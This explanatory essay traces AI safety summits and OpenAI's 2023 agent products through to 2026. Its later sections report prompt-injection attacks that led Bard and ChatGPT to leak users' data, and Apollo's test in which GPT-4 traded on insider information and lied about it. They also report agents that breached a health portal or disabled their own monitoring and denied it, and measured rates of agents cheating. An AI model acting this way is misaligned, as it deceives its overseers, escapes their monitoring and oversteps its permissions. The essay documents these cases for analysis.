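If a test gave a warning before the next level's protections were ready, Anthropic would pause training. It could resume once the protections were in place, or if it decided the test had been too cautious and wrote a new one. Mowshowitz worried that the option to replace the test made it too easy to dismiss a warning, but he conceded that people avoid giving a warning they can never withdraw. In *On 'Responsible Scaling Policies' (RSPs)* (2023), he concluded that Anthropic had something close to a responsible policy for releasing models, and that nobody had one for training them.

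### The missing discussion of agents

Kanjun Qiu, who runs an AI company and attended the summit, reported almost no discussion of agents there. She suspected that the agents of 2023 were too mediocre for officials to imagine better ones, much as officials had not grasped what GPT-3 implied until ChatGPT appeared. She also reported researchers' complaints that safety tests are static and do not fit workflows in which the model is only one step.

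If governments rely on tests of a model answering questions, they learn little about what it will do when given tools and a goal. Mowshowitz called the omission unfortunate for this reason, and wrote that there is "no plausible world" in which capabilities keep advancing and agents are not everywhere.

Participants broadly agreed that the danger over the next couple of years was people giving models too much control, rather than models seizing it. Mowshowitz agreed and expected people to hand over control as soon as it was profitable, as he argued on economic grounds in AI #37. He was right that agents would spread. His claim about control is harder to check, because people who delegate a task to a model may still be able to take it back.

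### What became of the promises

The summits continued, but safety became a smaller part of them. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement.

China signed the Paris AI summit's declaration in February 2025, but the US and Britain refused, as Hallam (2025) reports in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*. Vice-President JD Vance warned at the summit against "excessive regulation", while the British government said the text lacked practical clarity, according to Computing's *UK and US decline to back AI pact*. The organisers had by then replaced "Safety" with "Action" in the summit's name, and the statement opened with the public interest and digital divides.

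The US, China, Britain and more than 80 other countries and organisations endorsed the declaration of the "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Mowshowitz had called Bletchley a success because it led to more summits, and by that measure it did succeed. But the special cooperation on frontier risks that he had welcomed in the Bletchley Declaration did not grow as more countries and organisations signed on.

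The plan for shared evidence was more successful. Bengio led an interim scientific report in 2024, the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. The second edition warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes good test results less reassuring.

Governments also got to run some of the promised tests. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Both institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Both still evaluate models, with much of the emphasis on national security. The weak wording of 2023 mattered, because the American order of June 2026 still left access before release formally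 voluntary.

By December 2025 twelve companies had published safety frameworks, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) put the median score at about 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have reached 54%. The assessors found the commitments so vague that outsiders often could not tell whether a company had kept them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) says the leading companies' frameworks became fuller as legal deadlines approached in the US and EU, but still "have weak teeth".

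Anthropic's promise to pause was the firmest of the 2023 commitments, but the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its policy. The Future of Life Institute still rates Anthropic's framework as comparatively detailed and notes its commitment to outside audits, but wants the company to restore the pause commitments.

A company can argue that pausing alone achieves little if its rivals carry on. Some participants at Bletchley had made that argument about scaling in general, and Mowshowitz replied that anyone who continues for that reason is also one of the rivals who won't stop. METR had drawn a more practical conclusion when it introduced scaling policies in 2023. It expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and saw them as a first step companies could take before governments acted.

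## OpenAI's DevDay and the first products for building agents

Attendees at the Bletchley summit had hardly discussed agents. Four days after it ended, OpenAI held DevDay in San Francisco and offered developers tools for building agents, along with a cheaper and more capable version of GPT-4.

### GPT-4 Turbo

The new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had a context window of 128,000 tokens, which OpenAI compared to more than 300 pages of text. It knew about events up to April 2023. Developers paid $0.01 per 1,000 tokens of input and $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of output, while the standard GPT-4 cost $0.03 and $0.06. In dollars, a request with I input tokens and O output tokens cost:

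(0.01 × I + 0.03 × O) / 1,000

Suppose a developer sent a 6,000-token report (about 4,500 words) and got back a 1,000-token summary. With GPT-4 Turbo, the input cost 6 cents and the output 3 cents, for a total of 9 cents. With GPT-4, the input cost 18 cents and the output 6 cents, for a total of 24 cents. The saving was larger on long documents because the version of GPT-4 with a 32,000-token window cost twice as much as the standard one.

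Mowshowitz thought the price cut and the newer knowledge were a big deal, and noted that the context window was now longer than Claude 2's. Greg Kamradt, a developer, tested how well the model used the window by placing a fact at different depths in documents of different lengths and asking the model for it. Recall began to fall above about 73,000 tokens. The model did worst when the fact was between 7% and 50% of the way through, but it found a fact at the very beginning whatever the document's length. Kamradt advised developers not to assume that the model would find everything, and to send it less text where they could.

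GPT-4 Turbo did less well on another test, which Mowshowitz reported a week later and which counted how many matches a model returned from a long text. It did better than Claude 2 below about 27,000 tokens, but at 64,000 Claude 2 returned three times as many matches. The two tests' results are compatible if finding one fact is easier than finding many. Mowshowitz advised staying well below the context limit, though he was glad it was high.

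OpenAI also announced many smaller improvements. GPT-4 Turbo could take images as input, and developers could add image generation, starting at 4 cents a picture, and synthetic speech in six voices. OpenAI promised to pay the legal costs of business customers and developers who faced copyright claims over its products. Mowshowitz called this a great idea unless it destroyed the company. He was most pleased by a minor item, a plan to show developers the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each point, because he thinks the spread of possible answers is more informative than the one the model gives.

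### Custom GPTs

OpenAI also let people make their own versions of ChatGPT. It named these "GPTs", which Mowshowitz called a horrible name. A GPT consists of written instructions, optional uploaded files, and a choice of tools such as web search or image generation. The maker describes the idea in an ordinary chat, and a builder program fills in the settings. The underlying model stays the same, but it starts each conversation with the maker's instructions and can look things up in the files.

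On stage, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a chatbot to mentor startup founders by uploading a lecture he had given. Casey Newton, who attended, writes in Platformer's *How OpenAI is building a path toward AI agents* that he made one to copy-edit his newsletter without writing any code. He had already been using ChatGPT to check his columns. About seven in ten of the errors it flagged weren't real, but he was grateful for the other corrections.

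Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI, gave a custom GPT more than 1,000 pages of rules for a very complex game. The GPT worked out how to play and helped him create a character, but it also invented some details and missed others. He noticed only because he was checking the rules himself.

Mollick thought custom GPTs were mostly a gain in convenience, since people who had never shared their prompts were now sharing custom GPTs. A less impressed user called them "a Google Docs for prompts". Mowshowitz, who believes that small inconveniences put people off more than they realise, thought even a slightly easier interface could matter a lot. His own first attempt at a useful custom GPT failed, though he admits he was not trying very hard.

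Most custom GPTs only talked, so they were not agents. But a maker could also connect one to other services, which let it take at least small actions. In one demonstration, an OpenAI employee used a custom GPT to look for clashes in her calendar and then send a colleague a message about them.

### How the Assistants API worked

The Assistants API was for programmers who wanted something similar inside their own software. An API is an interface through which one program uses another. An online shop, for example, could use the Assistants API to build an assistant that answers questions about orders and changes delivery dates.

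1. The shop's programmer creates an *assistant*, a stored object that holds the choice of model, some instructions and a list of tools. Two of the tools are functions in the shop's own software. One looks up an order and the other changes its delivery date. The model receives only a description of each function and of the details it needs.
2. A customer writes that order 4417 has to arrive on Friday. The shop's software creates a *thread*, the stored record of the conversation, and adds the message to it.
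3. The software starts a *run*, which applies the assistant to the thread. It then has to keep checking whether the run has finished.
4. The model reads the instructions and the thread, and decides that it needs the details of the order. It cannot open the shop's database. It writes a short structured request that names the lookup function and the order number, and the run pauses.
5. The shop's software reads the request, queries the database and sends back the result: the order is still in the warehouse and due on Monday.
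6. The model reads the result and asks for the second function, with Friday as the new date. The shop's software makes the change, or refuses it, and reports back.
7. The model writes a reply to the customer, and the run ends.

The model produces only text. It selects which function to request, with what details, and when to stop. The shop's software does everything that has an effect outside the conversation, so the programmer can make it check that the order belongs to this customer or wait for an employee's approval. Programmers lose that protection if they let the software carry out every request automatically.

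Two other tools ran on OpenAI's servers. Code Interpreter executed model-written programs in an isolated environment, and Retrieval searched uploaded files.

The example also shows why prices matter so much for agents. A model has no memory between steps, so it reads the whole thread again each time. If each of n steps adds k tokens, the total input is:

k + 2k + ... + nk = k × n(n + 1) / 2

Ten steps of 500 tokens produce a thread of 5,000 tokens, but the developer pays for 27,500 tokens of input. That input cost about 83 cents with GPT-4 and 28 cents with GPT-4 Turbo.

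### What Mowshowitz and Altman expected

Mowshowitz found most of the package incremental and welcome. He thought faster answers and better integration would matter more in the short term than custom GPTs, although he expected custom GPTs to add a lot of value as people learned to build them. He regarded Altman's startup mentor as a configuration of a language model and saw no danger in it.

The Assistants API made Mowshowitz less comfortable. After AutoGPT disappointed, he expected other agents to do the same, because "agents are where claims of utility go to die". But he thought OpenAI might have made agents work, since it knew its own models better than outsiders did. He wrote that anyone who was not a little nervous about that was probably making a mistake. He also pointed out that all this infrastructure would already be in place when GPT-5 arrived.

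These two reactions are consistent. He thought the products were harmless because the model was too weak to do much with them, and that reason would no longer hold with a better model, even if the products stayed the same.

Some developers were far more excited. McKay Wrigley called DevDay a "1000x improvement", having first typed 100x. Mowshowitz replied that "ten times better" can reasonably mean good enough to displace an established product. By that measure, he would credit OpenAI with one such improvement and maybe two, but 1000x would require three. There was better evidence that OpenAI could replace some existing services. One developer had already removed two outside services from his code and cut his monthly bills. Mowshowitz expected OpenAI to put a number of startups out of business this way, and he thought customers would be better off.

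After the event, Newton asked Altman which actions OpenAI was comfortable letting GPT-4 take on the internet. Platformer reports that Altman said clear, direct actions were acceptable for now, but anything that involved high-level planning was not.

That line is hard to draw in practice. Looking up an order and changing a date are direct actions, but a model that sequences twenty such actions to reach a goal is planning. The model could call one function after another in a single run, so whether it was planning depended largely on what developers built. The restriction was also easy to keep in 2023 because GPT-4 was bad at long plans.

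### Two warnings about models with tools

AI #37 contains two pieces of evidence about what could go wrong. The first is the theft of data from Google's Bard, which had recently gained the ability to read a user's email and documents. A document can come from a stranger, and the one in this case contained instructions for Bard. Bard followed them as if they came from its user and sent private data to an outside server.

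This is prompt injection, an attack in which a model reads text containing instructions and follows them. It works because the model receives both instructions and information as text. In the shop example, a customer could hide an instruction in the delivery notes, and the model would read it when the lookup function returned the order. The shop's software could still refuse a forbidden change, but it could not easily spot a permitted change that the customer did not want.

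OpenAI had the same problem. A week after DevDay, Mowshowitz reported that a malicious web page could make ChatGPT leak a user's uploaded files. The researcher who demonstrated this said OpenAI had known of the root cause since April. Mowshowitz assumed that nobody knew how to fix it, so OpenAI could either accept the risk or cripple its product. He thought offering such systems was mostly fine if users knew about the danger. That seems right when users risk only their own files, but less so when a company connects a model to its customers' records.

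The second piece of evidence is Apollo Research's trading test, which the company presented at the Bletchley summit. *An AI bot performed insider trading and deceived its users* (Hogg, 2023) describes a video of the test. GPT-4 played Alpha, an investment manager for a fictional firm in financial trouble. A user told it about an unannounced surprise merger and warned that management would not be happy if it traded on the information. At first the model declined to trade because the risk was too high. The user then reminded it of the merger, said a downturn could finish the firm, and added, "We're all counting on you." The model reasoned that the firm's survival outweighed the risk of insider trading, and bought the shares.

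In a separate chat with its manager, the AI attributed the trade to market information and internal discussion. When she asked directly whether it had known about the merger, it falsely said no.

The user pushed the model hard to trade, and it made the trade only after a second attempt. The lie is more worrying because the manager had not pressed the model to hide anything.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, was among those who objected that Apollo had not published its methods. Viewers of the video could not tell how often GPT-4 behaved like this, or how many versions of the story Apollo had tried first. Mowshowitz looked forward to the promised technical report, but he thought organisations that test models may need to keep some methods secret, because publishing them could spoil the tests or teach people dangerous techniques. If so, outsiders will often have to take alarming results partly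 on trust.

### What became of the products

OpenAI has retired, or set a date for retiring, all the main products from that day. The table also includes Agent Builder, which came two years later.

| Product | Launched | End date set by OpenAI | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 23 October 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Assistants API | November 2023 | 26 August 2026 | Responses and Conversations APIs |
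| Custom GPTs | November 2023 | 11 December 2026 (most Enterprise customers) | Plugins |
| Agent Builder | October 2025 | 30 November 2026 | Agents SDK or workspace agents |

OpenAI opened a store for custom GPTs in January 2024. Owners of personal accounts can no longer make or publish new ones, according to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*, though they can still use those that exist. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* sets firm dates for business customers. Most of them lost the ability to create custom GPTs on 26 October 2026, and some have until February 2027 before their existing ones stop working. The replacement is a plugin that combines instructions, reference files and connected apps. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* says that people who can use a public custom GPT today will not necessarily have access to the plugin that replaces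 it.

OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* explains what happened to each part of the Assistants API. Threads, which could hold only messages, became conversations, which also record the model's requests for tools and the results. Runs became responses, where a program sends a list of items and gets a list back without having to keep checking for the result. The developer's own code now manages the loop between the model and its tools, including what to do when a step fails. Assistants became reusable "prompts", but OpenAI began retiring those in June 2026, before it had shut down the Assistants API, so developers who had followed the advice early had to move twice.

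At its DevDay in October 2025, OpenAI launched AgentKit, a set of tools that included Agent Builder, a visual canvas for arranging an agent's steps, and ChatKit, a ready-made chat window. Eight months later it announced the end of Agent Builder but kept ChatKit, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. It now directs people to write their agents in code or use workspace agents in ChatGPT. One possible reason is that people have less need to lay out an agent's steps when the model plans well.

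OpenAI's workspace agents do the high-level planning that Altman ruled out in his 2023 answer. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) calls them "an evolution of GPTs" and says they handle complex tasks and long-running workflows. The agents are now limited by permissions that the customer's organisation sets, rather than by how far ahead they may plan.

Mowshowitz's remark about GPT-5 turned out half right. OpenAI released the model in August 2025, the same month it told developers that it would close the Assistants API. The API's successor was already available and could do more, including searching the web and operating a computer.

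### Agents in 2026

Agents can now take on much larger tasks than they could in 2023. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, although credit for the method is in dispute.

The failures have also become real. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In the most serious public case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia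 plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

Later in October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring of them. One agent then falsely denied having done so. ABC News reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that the company thought this could be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. As in Apollo's demonstration, a forbidden act was followed by a lie about it, but this time nobody had staged it. A company's list of its own incidents doesn't show how often they happen, because it leaves out the tasks that went well and the failures nobody noticed.

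Tests can give a rate. Gray Swan, a security startup, measured how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios and published the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Developers can evidently make agents that cheat much less than others do, but even the best figure is uncomfortable at scale. If an agent cheated independently in 0.8% of its tasks, the chance of at least one case in 100 tasks would be:

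1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 0.55

This may be too pessimistic, because ordinary work might tempt agents less often than Gray Swan's scenarios do. It could also be too optimistic for agents that work in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Sumer Vaid studied agents that rarely cheated when working alone. After they saw a teammate cheat and get away with it, 94% of them cheated too.
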